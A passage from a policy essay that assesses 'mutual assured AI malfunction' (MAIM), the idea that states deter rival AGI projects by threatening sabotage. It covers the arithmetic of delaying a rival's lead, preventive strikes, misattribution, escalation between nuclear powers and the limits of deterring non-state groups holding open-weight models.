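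A rival could spy on the project, quietly corrupt its models, hack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is already easy enough for this kind of deterrence to be the default, and that governments need only recognise their situation, without long treaty negotiations.

The effect on the race is easy to see. If B can delay A's project by *s* months, A's lead falls to

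*d* + *T*ᵦ − *T*ₐ − *s*

If each side needs six months to finish and B detects A's project after one, B can catch up by delaying A by only one month. In the five-month case, B doesn't notice A's project until it is finished, which is too late to sabotage it. A can also sabotage B, so both may end up slower. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts this as an advantage, because in an ordinary race each side tries to slow the other while speeding itself up.

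But the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction is somewhat misleading. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before anyone has attacked it, based on what it thinks a rival is building. Israel did this at Osirak and in Iran, so MAIM would make a general rule of the preventive strikes that critics of nuclear latency most fear.

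### Objections to sabotage

Sabotage works only if a rival can see what to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's AI development and do enough damage to it. A rival could find a giant new data centre but might miss further training of an existing model, like the work that produced GLM-5.3.

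Mistakes also become more likely as the number of rivals grows. On Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's account, a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. Suppose each rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. The chance of an unnecessary attack is then 10 per cent with one rival, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten. More rivals would also be more likely to catch a project that really was dangerous. Still, if many states were capable of sabotage, it might not be safe for anyone to run a large AI project for any purpose.

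The victim of sabotage may not know who was responsible. If engineers blame a ruined training run on their own mistakes, their government has no reason to give up and will probably try again. It may also blame the wrong country, or the culprit may not be a country at all, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If a similar attack hit a military laboratory during a crisis, its government might act before it knew who was responsible.

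Escalation is a larger worry. *Against racing to AGI* considers what would happen if AI made projects much harder to hack or infiltrate. Only missile strikes would then be left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would take an enormous risk by bombing the other's data centres. If neither believed the other would do it, the threat would deter neither. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This would make the threat more believable but may also make an attack more likely.

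A state could also bury its data centres or spread its computing among many sites. The three reply that a hardened project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees, and that a rival could sabotage it during its long construction. They add that a rival could threaten something else the state values, long before the project started operating. These answers are fair for a large project that takes years to build, but much weaker for a state that trains a model on thousands of chips it already uses for other work. They help little once the state has copied the finished model to several places.

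MAIM therefore looks most plausible between two great powers with huge, visible projects and good spies. A middle-sized country might hack an American laboratory, but it could hardly bomb one, while either superpower could do both to a joint European project of the kind Leicht imagines. MAIM would be deterrence between the United States and China, but it could easily become a ban that they impose on everyone else.

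### Holders who are not states

Deterrence works best against a known opponent with something to lose. A government has cities, armed forces and territory that others can find, while a criminal group with a copy of GLM-5.3 may have only a few rented servers and no public name. The group also has no interest in leading a race, because it needs only enough capability to attack a badly protected hospital.

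Punishment still discourages most people, but the more people who have a capability, the more will remain undeterred. If 100,000 groups and individuals could use an open-weight model for serious attacks, and the threat of prison stopped 99.9 per cent of them, 100 would remain, even though a threat that reliable would look like a great success between two states.

Nuclear latency offers little experience of this problem. Schelling thought that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, but someone would have to produce it first, and no terrorist group is known to have built an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Biotechnology is a closer comparison, since many private laboratories can handle dangerous organisms. Some supporters of potential arsenals are encouraged by the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons even though the technology is widespread. Ford is not reassured,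 because nobody can verify the treaty, some members have kept secret programmes, and terrorists presumably have fairly easy access to the technology.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect MAIM to stop terrorists, so they also propose controls on chips and model weights. For models that people have already downloaded, governments have to rely on the kind of preparation Toner recommends.

Governments can sometimes hold a state responsible for groups on its territory, as the United States did when it attacked Taliban-ruled Afghanistan in 2001 for sheltering al-Qaeda. This is harder with AI, because members of a group can work from several countries and run their model in another. Attacks by a gang and a foreign intelligence service may also look alike if both use the same open-weight model, so a government that expects sabotage from its rivals could easily retaliate against one of them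 for the gang's attack.
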